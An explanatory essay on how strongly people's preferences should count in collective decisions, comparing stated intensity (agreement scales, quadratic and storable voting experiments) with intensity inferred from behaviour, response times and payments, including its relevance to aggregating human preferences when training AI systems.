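# Stated and AI-inferred preference intensity in collective decisions

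## What preference intensity is and three ways to learn it

Preference intensity is how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Most methods of collective decision ignore it and count only how many people prefer each option. Somebody who would mildly like a new road and somebody who would lose a home to it get one vote each. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) write that majority rule with one vote per person gives everyone an equal chance to influence the outcome but gives no extra weight to people whose interests are stronger.

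A group that wants to give stronger preferences extra weight has to find out how much each person cares. It can ask people directly, or someone else, which could now be an AI system, can infer it from what people do, what they pay, or what a language model predicts they would say. Asking and inferring can produce different numbers, which can change which option wins.

### Orientation and intensity

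In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) represent the direction and strength of a person's preference about a proposed reform as a single number between −1 and 1. The closer the number is to 1, the more likely the person is to spend time, effort or money supporting the reform, for example by turning out to vote for it. The closer it is to −1, the more likely they are to do the same to oppose it. People near 0 are unlikely to do either. The sign of the number is the preference orientation, meaning whether the person favours or opposes the reform, and its absolute value is the preference intensity. For example, people at 0.2 and 0.9 both favour the reform, but the person at 0.9 cares more about it. Someone at −0.9 opposes it as strongly as the person at 0.9 favours it.

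The number always compares the reform with the way things are now. Someone who feels strongly about health care but is quite happy with the present system can therefore have only a moderate preference about a proposal to change it. Intensity can also rise or fall because the present arrangements changed, even if the person's values stayed the same. Nobody can observe the number. Cavaillé and colleagues treat it as a summary of a complicated mental state, which researchers can only measure imperfectly.

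Their number measures action, which is close to how much a person stands to gain or lose but isn't the same thing. Someone with a lot to lose may be too tired or resigned to act, and a keen partisan may give money over a policy that will barely affect them. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that power in a decision should be proportional to people's stakes, meaning its effect on their interests, understood broadly as human flourishing. They say that strong feelings about an issue typically aren't enough to earn someone more power, so accepting their argument doesn't commit a person to weighting votes by strength of feeling.

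### What a yes-or-no vote leaves out

Ordinal information, which is what an ordinary ballot collects, gives only the order of the options, for instance that a person ranks A above B and B above C. Cardinal information also gives the size of the gaps, for instance that the person prefers A to B strongly but B to C only slightly.

Suppose two towns each have to choose between A and B. In the first, nobody cares, and people tick a box on a whim. In the second, half the town desperately wants A and the other half desperately wants B. Both towns vote 50–50, so the ballots don't show the difference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to the training of AI systems, gives this as the basic limit of asking each person for a single comparison. A coin toss would do in the first town, but in the second it would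 be worth a lot of effort to look for a compromise.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. In their model, every option is a point in space and every voter is an arrow. An option's utility (here, how good it is for that voter) depends on how far it lies along the voter's arrow. If half the voters are close to one arrow and the other half are close to its opposite, then half will pick each option in any pair a pollster shows them, whichever arrow we started from. Every option also has an average utility of zero. But options that lie along the arrow please one half and upset the other, while options at right angles to it matter little to anyone. One comparison per voter can't reveal which options are divisive, but two comparisons put to the same voter can, as can a single question about whether the voter *strongly* prefers one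 option to the other.

They also show that one plain comparison per voter, without any measure of intensity, is enough in their model to find the option with the highest total utility, but this result relies on two assumptions. Every arrow in the model has the same length, so no voter cares more about everything than any other voter does, and the pollster can choose comparisons in any direction. Real committees face two or three fixed options and people who care by different amounts. Halpern and colleagues show that in general, even with just two options, identical vote shares can come from populations whose total welfare differs. The exception is a population whose members answer with some randomness and whose chance of picking the better option rises in exact proportion to the size of the gap, which is unlikely to be true of real people.

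*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous yes-or-no answers determine only the overall direction of preference. The same data could come from a population with lasting differences of opinion or from one in which many people would have answered "neither" if the form had let them.

### Sixty people against forty

Take a hundred people who must choose between A and B. Sixty prefer A with intensity 1, and forty prefer B with intensity 3. (The units are arbitrary. On the scale from −1 to 1 the two camps could sit at 0.25 and −0.75, and only the ratio between them matters.) A majority vote picks A, 60 to 40. Now add up intensities instead:

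- for A: 60 × 1 = 60
- for B: 40 × 3 = 120

B wins by 120 to 60. Brighouse and Fleurbaey explain why someone might want this result. If each vote is weighted in exact proportion to the voter's stake, the winning side is always the one whose members gain more in total than the others lose. The weights have to be set again for each pair of options, they add, because a person with a lot at stake between A and B may hardly care about B against C. They also observe that when a 40% minority has high stakes and a 60% majority has low ones, the minority can win without weights if enough of the majority abstains. With our hundred people, at least 21 of the sixty would have to abstain, which the minority can't count on.

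The forty don't need the full 3 to win. If *w* is the intensity counted for each of them, B wins when 40 × *w* is more than 60, that is, when *w* is more than 1.5. At 1.6 the group gets B, and at 1.4 it gets A. Whoever sets *w* therefore decides the outcome, even if all hundred people vote honestly and nobody tampers with the ballots, and that may be someone other than the voters.

Sometimes even a cleverer counting rule can't avoid the need for that number. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) proves that with three or more voters, there are populations for which no ordinal rule is optimal. In its example, two voters have high stakes in a reform, and each is about equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100. A third will gain or lose 1. The rule must treat ballots anonymously, so when there are two yes votes and one no, the no may come from the voter who would lose 1 or from one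 who would lose 100. The best a pure counting rule can do is require unanimity, for an average gain of 21/8, or about 2.6. A planner who knew the size of each voter's gain or loss would adopt the reform whenever both high-stakes voters wanted it, for an average gain of 5.

### Asking, reading behaviour and predicting

The obvious way to learn *w* is to ask. Stated intensity is intensity as the person reports it, on a scale from "a little" to "a great deal", in words, or by spending a budget of credits on votes. In quadratic voting, for example, each person has a fixed number of credits, and casting *n* votes on one issue uses *n* squared of them. The person knows things about their own life that no one else does, and their report has authority because it is their own. The weakness is that people can exaggerate on a plain scale without giving anything up. Cavaillé and colleagues worry in particular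 about people who pick the strongest answer out of loyalty to their party. A budget discourages exaggeration, because credits spent on one issue can't be used on the others.

The second way to learn intensity is from behaviour, especially what people give up. When an AI makes the estimate, the result is one kind of inferred intensity. Cavaillé and colleagues told survey respondents that they might win $100 in a lottery and asked whether they would give part of it to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Months later, they gave some of the same people a chance to write to their senators about real bills. Economists often use willingness to pay, which is the most money a person would give up to get an outcome. Halpern and colleagues mention a fainter signal, the time a person takes to answer a comparison, which can carry information about intensity that the answer alone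 lacks. An AI system could in principle combine many of these signals. Sacrifices are hard to fake, but measuring them on more than one or two issues is expensive, and $100 is a bigger sacrifice for some people than for others.

The third way is for the AI to predict how a person would answer a question that nobody has asked them. Halpern and colleagues describe AI systems that adapt to individual users by treating each user's tastes as a blend of a few components that all users share. The system works out the blend from a handful of answers and extrapolates from it. A digital twin is a language model that is given one person's data and instructed to answer as that person would. In generative social choice, a language model writes candidate statements for a group and predicts how each participant would rate them. Prediction requires few resources and can cover any number of issues, including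 new ones. It is also the only one of the three ways that doesn't require the person to do anything about the question at hand.

### The objection to weighting anyone's vote

Some people would reject the weighted count however good the numbers were. Estlund's *One Person, at Least One Vote?* quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who considered a breach of "one person one vote" perhaps the most obvious political inequality. Estlund adds that the precept has come close to being a dogma. Guerrero's *Power Inversion Democracy* gives the standard case for equal votes, which is that they express equal respect and equal consideration of everyone's interests, give each person as much power as is compatible with everyone else having the same, and leave no one subordinate to anyone else. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* describes the complaint of citizens whose votes count for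 less. If one citizen's vote counts once and another's counts twice, the second seems to have power over the first, and a whole society run that way looks like a hierarchy.

Better measurement doesn't resolve this objection. The sixty could agree that the forty care three times as much and still object to their own votes counting a third as much.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that the argument from respect rests on an unstated assumption that stakes are roughly equal. Where stakes are plainly unequal, they find equal votes disrespectful, because they put people with a lot to lose under the will of people who hardly care. Equal votes are then a special case that suits general elections, where they think citizens' stakes are comparable. They also point out that unequal weights are already common. When a town decides its local affairs, for example, everyone outside it has a weight of zero.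 Because the weights Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose are set for each decision, someone who counts triple in one may count for little in the next. This weakens the charge of hierarchy, but the charge would return if the same people received heavy weights year after year.

Philosophers disagree about whether votes should have equal weight. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues that unequal weights are sometimes more just than equal ones, even by the standard of people relating as equals. *Having enough of a say* (2025) argues that one can justify one person, one vote without believing in equal political power. It lists Brighouse, for a 1996 work, among the defenders of political equality, so at least one participant in the debate has argued on both sides. Equal weights also have a practical advantage, because they are the only ones that nobody has to estimate.

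### When an AI defers to what people choose

Training a language model already involves something like an election. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train the model towards the preferred answers. They rarely take into account how strongly people hold these preferences. Halpern and colleagues argue that when people disagree, training aggregates their preferences, because it reduces conflicting judgments to one score. Ge and colleagues note that developers usually discard respondents' identities and may be left with a single bit of information per person.

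Now suppose a far more capable AI defers to human choice, carrying out what people collectively want even where it would have chosen differently. People will still disagree, so the AI needs a rule for combining their preferences. If it counts everyone equally, the hundred people get A. If it weighs intensities, it needs a value for *w*. It might estimate everyone's stakes without asking, from what they have bought and written and how long they hesitated, and then act on its own estimate. It would choose A if it estimated *w* at 1.4 and B if it estimated 1.6, and in both cases its operators could sincerely report that it had deferred to the public. A system that makes thousands of decisions a day on people's behalf can't avoid this problem by holding a vote on each one.

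Long before language models, Brighouse and Fleurbaey considered a related worry about why we would need to vote if we could measure stakes precisely. They answer that stakes show how much a decision matters to a person, but not which option that person favours. An official may know that the households beside a river have the most at stake in the choice of a flood plan without knowing which plan they favour, so the official still needs their votes. This answer works well for an official with a rough sense of who is affected, but less well for a model that also claims to predict which option people favour, because votes would then add no information. People who still want a vote in that case need a different reason, such as the chance that the model is wrong, or a right to be asked.

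## The case for letting people state how much they care

The best argument for asking people how much they care is that an outsider would otherwise need a lot of information to work it out. Cavaillé and colleagues show this with a simple formula. Suppose gun laws run from 0 (no restrictions) to 1 (a total ban), the present law is at 0.2, and a reform would move it to 0.6. Each person has an ideal law on this scale and a weight for how much they care about gun policy in general. Their dissatisfaction with a law is the square of its distance from their ideal, multiplied by the weight. Their preference intensity is the difference between their dissatisfaction with the present law and their dissatisfaction with the reform.

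A person whose ideal is 0.9 and whose weight is 0.5 has a loss of 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.245 under the present law and 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045 under the reform, so their intensity is 0.2. A second person cares twice as much about guns (weight 1) but has an ideal of 0.5. Their loss is 0.09 under the present law and 0.01 under the reform, so their intensity is only 0.08, less than half the first person's. To work out these intensities, an outsider would need every person's ideal and weight on every issue. People can often say how much a change would matter to them without doing this calculation, including for reasons that don't yet show up in data about them. A couple planning to have a baby next year, for example, know they care about parental leave before they buy a pram or anything else that would show it.

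A stated answer is also easy to check, because the person who gave it can see it and object if somebody misuses it. In the quadratic voting survey that Cavaillé and colleagues ran, respondents could see their remaining credits and go back over their votes until they were satisfied. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, showed each respondent a summary of their priorities, let them change it and asked them to confirm it. A number that an AI system worked out from someone's shopping is much harder to dispute. There is also a moral argument that people are entitled to speak for their own priorities even when a machine could guess them correctly.

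### Agreement scales and importance questions

The most common instrument is the agreement scale, which survey researchers call a Likert item. In the version that Cavaillé and colleagues used, respondents first say whether they favour a proposal, oppose it or do neither. Those who favour or oppose it then say whether they do so a great deal, moderately or a little. Researchers code the answers from −3 (oppose a great deal) to +3 (favour a great deal), with 0 for neither.

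A personal-importance question adds a second answer, from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important"). Cavaillé and colleagues multiplied the two answers to get a score between −15 and +15. Someone who moderately favours a higher minimum wage and finds it extremely important scores 2 × 5 = 10. Someone who favours it a great deal but finds it not at all important scores 3, the same as someone who favours it a little and rates its importance 3.

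Somebody still has to turn the words into numbers. A respondent who ticks "moderately" hasn't said that they care twice as much as one who ticks "a little", but a researcher who codes the answers as 2 and 1 treats them as if they had. In the earlier example, sixty of a hundred people prefer A and forty prefer B. If the sixty all tick "a little" and the forty all tick "moderately", these codes make B win by 80 to 60. If the researcher codes "moderately" as 1.4 instead, A wins by 60 to 56.

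*Hidden Distances* (2026) examines the spacing between answers in voting advice applications, online tools that match voters with candidates by comparing their answers on agreement scales. This spacing is an undocumented design decision that affects how parties fare, how moderate candidates do against those with stronger stances, and how women do against men. Respondents don't space the scale evenly either. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), people rated their own height and weight on scales from 0 to 10 and then gave the real figures. On average, the relationship between the ratings and the real figures was not a straight line.

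Finer scales can recover some of the lost detail. In *Simple Surveys* (2019), rating items on a continuous slider took about 50% longer than answering simpler questions, but the ratings better predicted how people would compare items they hadn't been asked to compare. People can still drag a slider to the end every time.

### When exaggeration costs nothing

Suppose the forty honestly tick "a great deal" (3 points each) and the sixty honestly tick "a little" (1 point each). B wins by 120 to 60, as before. If 31 of the sixty exaggerate and tick "a great deal", A wins by 122 to 120. If all sixty do, A wins by 180 to 120, the same ratio as 60 to 40. When everyone exaggerates as much as the form allows, the scores no longer show who cares more, and the result is the same as if each person had one vote.

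RadicalxChange promotes quadratic voting, and its introduction to the method, *Quadratic Voting*, argues that survey respondents have a reason to "shout" because they are competing for the group's attention. Their answers on agreement scales then cluster at the ends, making the group look more polarised than it is.

Party loyalty can have the same effect even when nobody is answering strategically. In the model that Cavaillé and colleagues set out, a respondent wants both to answer sincerely and to give the answer expected of a good Democrat or a good Republican, and the response is a weighted average of the two. Suppose a Republican sincerely puts a border wall at 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, the party's position is 1, and the two motives have equal weight. The response is 0.6. If the same person sincerely puts a federal spending cap at 0.6 and feels no party pressure about it, that response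 is also 0.6, so a researcher can't tell which of the two issues the person actually cares about. Asking how important each issue is doesn't necessarily help, because a loyal partisan may inflate the importance of whatever is high on the party's agenda.

Cavaillé and colleagues accept that a plain scale should be good enough for people who have settled opinions and no particular reason to misreport them. Earlier research had found that people who say they feel strongly are more likely to act on their views. But on the most partisan issues, where knowing who really cares would be most useful, so many people choose the strongest answer that there is little variation left to study.

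### Quadratic voting

In the quadratic version of the survey by Cavaillé and colleagues, each respondent had 100 credits to spend across ten issues. The cost in credits was the square of the number of votes cast for or against a proposal, so three votes cost 9 credits and ten cost all 100. Each extra vote on an issue cost more than the one before, with the fourth costing 7 credits and the tenth 19. A respondent could cast three votes on every issue for 90 credits, or cast 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 votes on five issues (49 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 1 = 100) and have none left for the other five.

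The price rises in this way so that people will cast votes in proportion to how much they care. Casella and Sanchez give the argument, which the economist Glen Weyl suggested to them. If a voter believes that each additional vote, on any issue, improves the chance of winning that issue by the same small amount, then the voter's expected gain from casting votes on an issue is proportional to the number of votes times how much the voter cares about the issue.

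Suppose the voter cares about parks three times as much as about parking and has 10 credits. Three votes on parks and one on parking use all 10 credits and score 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. Putting every credit on parks gives about 3.16 votes and scores 9.5. An even split gives about 2.24 votes on each and scores 8.9. The voter does best by casting votes in the ratio 3 to 1, the same as the ratio of the intensities. If each vote took one credit, the same voter would do best to put all ten on parks, and the ballot would show only which issue the voter cared about more.

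Casella and Sanchez admit that the belief this argument attributes to voters is a strong simplification. A vote is more likely to change the result on an issue that is nearly tied, so someone who follows the polls might move credits there from an issue they care about more. They reply that such differences may be too subtle for most voters to bother with. The votes also show only how one person's priorities compare with each other. Whether equal budgets make different people's votes comparable is a separate problem.

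A survey doesn't decide whether a law passes, so respondents can't use their budget to gain influence, but the budget can still limit exaggeration. In the Cavaillé model, a tight budget shrinks every answer towards zero, but shrinks it less on the issues where the person most minds moving away from the answer they would give without a budget. If *m* is how much they mind and *t* is the tightness of the budget, the answer shrinks to *m*/(*m* + *t*) of its former size. For the Republican whose answers were both 0.6, if *t* is 1 and *m* is 3 for the spending cap and 1 for the wall, the answers become 0.45 and 0.3, and the researcher can now tell them apart.

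That result depends on the person caring more about the issue they answer sincerely. Cavaillé and colleagues think this is likely, since people who have thought hard about an issue should want to express their real view, but they don't claim it is always true. The budget stops people from exaggerating about every issue at once, but they can still exaggerate about some. For example, a partisan who cares most about showing loyalty would spend credits on the party's issues and mislead everyone just as before.

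### Three instruments tested on 3,551 Americans

In October 2018 Cavaillé and colleagues asked 3,551 US adults, from a panel designed to represent the population, ten policy questions on topics including gun control, abortion, a border wall, equal pay, parental leave and a federal spending cap. They randomly assigned each person to answer using the plain scale, the scale with an importance question, or quadratic voting. Randomisation should make the three groups equally passionate on average, so if one group's answers match its behaviour more closely, the method is the likely reason.

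The first behaviour was donating from the $100 lottery prize. Respondents could give to one of four advocacy groups, two on gun control and two on immigration, and keep the rest. Four months later, 1,569 of them answered a second survey with two more tasks.

In one task, respondents said how much of a $100 prize they would share with a Republican, a Democrat and an Independent. The researchers then told them that the Independent had donated to a pro-immigration group and to a group that opposes gun control, and asked if they wanted to change the amount. Few respondents shared that combination of views. Someone who favored both immigration and gun control would approve of one donation and resent the other, so whether they cut the gift should depend on which issue they cared about more. The other task was the letter to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, which the researchers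 scored by length. Respondents wrote an average of only 59 characters on abortion and 76 on the minimum wage.

No advocacy group received any money, because the researchers found out too late that they couldn't use tax-exempt research funds for political purposes. The winners kept their whole prize instead. Respondents didn't know this when they chose, so their pledges are still some evidence about them. Each person could give to only one group, so the Independent's two donations were also impossible, and an attentive respondent might have noticed this.

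For each behaviour and instrument, Cavaillé and colleagues fitted a line showing how much the behaviour changed between the lowest and highest answers. A steeper line means the instrument better separates people who act from people who don't. The plain scale did reasonably well, with a clear positive slope on every outcome. The table shows how much steeper the other two instruments' lines were, in standard deviations of the behaviour, with standard errors in brackets. A gap of less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

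| Behaviour | Quadratic voting minus plain scale | Scale with importance question minus plain scale |
|---|---|---|
| Donation, gun groups | 0.59 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.10) |
| Donation, immigration groups | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.10) |
| Letter on the minimum wage | 0.03 (0.24) | 0.08 (0.19) |
| Letter on abortion | 0.68 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.17) |
| Punishment, in dollars | 0.46 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.33) |
| Punishment, as a share of the gift | 0.98 (0.37) | 0.38 (0.33) |

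Quadratic voting was clearly better on both donations. On gun control, the gap of 0.59 means that moving from one end of the answers to the other shifted donations by about $20 more under quadratic voting than on the plain scale. The evidence from the second survey is less consistent, partly because the sample was less than half the size. Cavaillé and colleagues write that the quadratic slopes there were at least twice those of the plain scale on all four outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 0.03 for the minimum-wage letters.

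They also report that adding the importance question made no statistically distinguishable difference on any of the six outcomes. The figures in the table come from a robustness check and are slightly more favorable to the question. The gap for the abortion letters is just over twice its standard error, and the two donation gaps together are unlikely to have arisen by chance (p = 0.005). So an importance question probably helps a little, and a budget helps more. In a direct comparison, quadratic voting did better than the importance version on the donations (p = 0.004), but the two were not statistically distinguishable on the later tasks (p = 0.27).

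The improvement seems to come from separating people who would otherwise all tick the same box. On the plain scale, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women and men. Under quadratic voting, the more votes people cast for equal pay, the more likely they were to be women. People who had just had a child or planned to have one likewise cast more votes for parental leave. Political scientists have often concluded that self-interest has little to do with people's opinions. Cavaillé and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they measured those opinions with agreement scales.

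However, the researchers lost 10% of the quadratic responses, compared with 4% for each of the other instruments. Some people gave up, and others started the survey twice, perhaps because they wanted to try again once they understood the method. Respondents also had to switch between two websites, which may have caused some of the losses, and an earlier quadratic survey had no such problem. Those who dropped out didn't differ noticeably from the rest in party or ideology. Losing an extra six people in every hundred is tolerable in a poll, but in a binding vote those people would lose their say.

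### Storable votes and quadratic voting in California

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1956 that an intense minority should be able to beat an indifferent majority, but he saw no practical way to arrange it, in part because intensity is hard to observe. Casella and Sanchez wanted to know whether voters could solve the problem themselves by choosing where to put their votes. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They asked them about four measures that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot, covering bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large bonds.

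Participants first voted for or against each of four measures and divided 100 points among them according to importance. Half then used storable votes, a method that gives voters a fixed stock of votes to spread over several decisions. In this case, each person had one ordinary vote per measure and one bonus vote to add to any measure. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5, or one worth 2. These weights are close to those from an exact square-root rule (1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2), and participants didn't have to do any arithmetic.

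Neither method changed any of the four results. One election with 300 voters is weak evidence, so Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each group of respondents and counted the votes again. They scored each method on a scale where 0% is the average result of deciding by coin toss and 100% means that every measure went to the side with more total importance points.

With both groups pooled, quadratic voting scored 97%, storable votes 94% and majority voting 89%. The differences between these averages weren't statistically significant. At least one minority won in 34% of the simulated quadratic elections and in 18% of those with storable votes. The two methods are therefore about equally good overall, but minorities win more often under quadratic voting and each win is worth less.

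The pooled figures rely on models of how people would vote. When Casella and Sanchez used the votes people had actually cast, the results were less favorable, though both methods still beat majority voting on average. Among the simulations in which a minority won at least one measure, 28% with storable votes and 36% with quadratic voting left the group worse off than a simple majority would have. People also concentrated their votes too much. Of those using quadratic voting, 40% chose the single red vote, although their own points implied that only 24% should have. With storable votes, 74% put the bonus vote on the measure they had rated highest.

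The 100 points are also self-reported, and nobody was paid to report them honestly. Casella and Sanchez were therefore comparing one kind of stated intensity with another. This comparison is a fair test of whether a voting rule turns priorities into results, but it can't show that people reported their priorities truthfully.

### Unformed opinions and mental effort

Many people have no settled view on a spending cap until someone asks them. An agreement scale lets them come up with an opinion on the spot, without any consequences. Defenders of quadratic voting argue that having to compare ten issues side by side may help people discover which ones they care about.

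If people work out their priorities by comparing issues, though, their answers will depend on which issues are on the list. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how including a wealth tax or reparations would have affected their results. Someone who cares passionately about a wealth tax would have had fewer credits left for the minimum wage, even though their view of it hadn't changed. Whoever writes the list therefore has some power over the measured intensities, much as a researcher does when assigning a number to "moderately" on a scale.

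Comparing issues is also hard. Some respondents will fall back on crude shortcuts, and others will run short of credits and choose more or less at random which issue to neglect. The standard errors in the Cavaillé experiment were about the same for all three instruments, which the researchers take to mean that quadratic voting picked up more noise along with more signal. They suggest that the budget may be too tight for some people and too loose for others.

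Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can use voting methods that let them state how much they care. In the laboratory experiments of *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2003), participants cast more votes when they cared more, though they didn't follow the optimal strategy. The group's results were still very close to what theory predicted for perfect players, and the researchers concluded that worries about complexity may not matter much in practice. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) compared ranking projects with cumulative voting, in which people divide a fixed number of points among projects and each point counts equally. Respondents rated cumulative voting 7.63 out of 10 for letting them express their preferences, compared with 6.06 for ranking, and 75% preferred cumulative voting. But they also leaned towards simplicity, with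 an average answer of 0.687 on a scale from 0 (a complex, accurate method) to 1 (a simple, less accurate one).

### Judging what people say by what they do

Cavaillé and colleagues decided which instrument was best by comparing people's answers with their behaviour, which fits their definition of intensity as readiness to act. They are open about following the many economists who distrust survey answers and prefer to infer preferences from choices that involve a sacrifice. Social psychologists more often assume that respondents are trying to answer honestly, if imperfectly. If someone said they cared a great deal about gun control and then kept the whole $100, the researchers counted that as evidence against the survey question, even though the person may simply have needed the money.

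Anyone who defends stated intensity with this experiment therefore accepts actions as the standard. A record of the donations would meet that standard perfectly without anyone having to answer a question. Cavaillé and colleagues justify asking people anyway by the cost of measuring behaviour on many issues. An AI system that could infer how much people care from thousands of their past choices would weaken that justification considerably.

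## The case for reading intensity from choices and payments

The main reason to trust behaviour over words is that a choice requiring time, money or effort is harder to fake. Someone who only pretends to care has to give up the same things as someone who does. Attending a planning meeting, for example, takes up a free evening, while ticking "a great deal" on a form takes a second.

Records of behaviour are also plentiful. Cavaillé and colleagues could measure behaviour on only a few issues, but an AI system could read existing records without asking anyone to fill in a form. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes. Platforms far less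 often learn what users say they want.

People sometimes misreport their views. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, cite research on 20 years of Swiss phone surveys, in which proposals with a liberal or public-spirited image had more support than they received when people voted.

### From choices to intensities

A record of choices shows what a person picked, so an AI needs a model of how people choose before it can say how much they cared. The usual model relies on the fact that people are inconsistent. Offer someone tea or coffee on a hundred mornings, and they may take tea on 73 of them. In the logit model, each option has a utility (here, how strongly the person favours it), and random noise disturbs every choice. The bigger the gap between the utilities, the less often the noise reverses the choice. If *P* is the probability of choosing A over B and *s* is the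 scale of the noise, then

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = (utility of A − utility of B) / *s*

The left-hand side is the log-odds, using natural logarithms. If *s* is 1, someone who chooses A 73% of the time has a gap of about 1, because log(0.73/0.27) is about 1. Choosing A 88% of the time implies a gap of about 2, and 95% a gap of about 3.

Developers commonly use this model, under the name Bradley–Terry, to turn people's comparisons into scores for training language models. But they usually apply it to many people who each choose once, which changes what it measures. Suppose the hundred people from earlier each pick their favourite, where sixty mildly prefer A and forty care three times as much about B. A gets 60% of the choices, and the model scores it higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. That gap depends only on how many people prefer each option, so A comes out ahead even though B should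 win if intensity is supposed to count.

Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, the model ranks each answer by how likely a random person is to prefer it to a random alternative. This is the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method that favours answers many people find acceptable over answers that fewer people badly want.

### Careless choosers and mild ones

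Even for one person who chooses many times, the formula gives only the gap divided by the noise. Someone who chooses carelessly has noisier choices, so they appear to care less. Alos-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time will tell* that nobody can work out preferences from noisy choices without making assumptions about the noise.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model that separates how cautious a person is from how strongly they prefer one option to another. As a person weighs two options, evidence drifts towards the better one at a speed equal to the utility gap, with random fluctuations. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a barrier, which is farther away for more cautious people. The log-odds of choosing the better option equal twice the distance to the barrier times the utility gap.

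Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer A by a gap of 1, but Ben is careless. Cara is as careful as Ana but prefers A by only 0.5. The model gives these results, with time in its own units:

| Person | Utility gap | Barrier | Chooses A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Cara | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |

From choices alone, Ben and Cara look identical, although Ben cares twice as much.

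Choices also stop being informative about intensity when preferences are strong. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare an answer that fixes an obvious spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so the logit model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Most training datasets also compare each pair of answers only once, so they can't show how often the same person would choose each answer.

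### What response times add

Ben answers four times as fast as Cara, so their decision times distinguish them. In the model, subtracting the share of times a person chooses B from the share they choose A, then dividing by their average decision time, gives the gap divided by the barrier. This is 1 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 0.5 for Cara. Unlike the log-odds, this measure makes careless Ben look keener than Ana. Multiplying the two measures cancels the barrier and leaves twice the square of the gap. Halving that and taking the square root gives a gap of 1 for both Ana and Ben, and 0.5 for Cara.

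Calculating intensity from choices and response times assumes that the evidence people weigh while deciding is equally noisy for everyone, and the choices and times can't show whether it is. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* avoids this problem because it only ranks options for one person at a time.

Response times add the most information when a preference is so strong that a person almost always chooses the same option. For someone with a barrier of 1, doubling the gap from 3 to 6 raises the share of choices for A from 99.8% to 99.999%. No realistic number of choices could detect that change, but the average decision time halves. In simulations based on three real datasets, the same paper found that adding response times led to fewer mistakes in identifying a person's favourite option. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) likewise reports that adding response times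 gave better results than choices alone on tests of image preferences, and notes that the times are essentially free to collect. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) lists willingness to pay and happiness among the other hidden quantities that response times provide information about.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani adapted the idea to surveys, in which each person answers a question only once. Their method compares how many people in each group chose an option and how quickly, and tests whether one group's average preference must be stronger under any model that fits the data. They first tried it on questions where they knew what to expect, such as which of two lines is longer and which of several ranked charities should get a donation, and the results matched.

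Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then surveyed a representative sample of the UK population on issues including inequality, gender discrimination and environmental policy. On almost 40% of the questions, the answers alone showed a statistically significant difference between groups that the method contradicted. They suspect that some people gave the socially acceptable answer. For example, a woman who opposes gender quotas might feel obliged to say she supports them.

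The UK questions have no known right answers, though, so the contradictions don't show which measure is wrong. The researchers also chose not to adjust for people's usual speed, even when comparing younger and older respondents. They say the adjustment would be easy and recommend it for any serious use of the method. Without it, a group that reads more slowly would appear to care less.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) provides less encouraging evidence. Its method compares response times only within similar batches, such as one person's own answers, and uses only their order from fastest to slowest. In simulations, it matched the standard approach with 61% to 83% of the data, but the researchers had generated the times so that stronger preferences led to faster answers.

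They then tried it on MultiPref, a real dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers written by language models. Response times were not a useful signal of preference strength there, probably because they included the time workers spent rating and justifying their choices. Workers had also said whether each preference was slight or clear, and this worked better than response times. But the gain over ignoring strength was only 0.6 percentage points on a separate benchmark and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). The best signal was how far four workers agreed, which added 3 points, but agreement measures how many people share a preference, so it wouldn't help an intense minority.

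### Willingness to pay

Asking about willingness to pay avoids some of these problems. It requires only one answer, and the answers have a natural spacing that the labels on an agreement scale lack, since $500 is five times $100.

Payments are hard to compare across people because a dollar matters more to some than to others. Economists often represent this by making utility (here, how well off a person is) equal to the logarithm of income. Losing 1% of income then lowers anyone's utility by about 0.01. Suppose a new park would raise two people's utility by 0.01 each. The one with an income of $20,000 would pay up to about $200 for it, and the one with $200,000 would pay up to about $2,000. Judged by these payments, the richer person's preference would look ten times as intense, even though both benefit equally.

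Differences of this size can outweigh a difference in how much people care. Suppose A would be worth 0.01 units to each of the sixty and B would be worth 0.03 to each of the forty, so that B is worth twice as much in total. If the sixty earn $200,000 and the forty earn $20,000, the sixty would pay about $119,000 in total and the forty about $24,000, so A wins by about five to one. If the incomes are swapped, B wins by about twenty to one.

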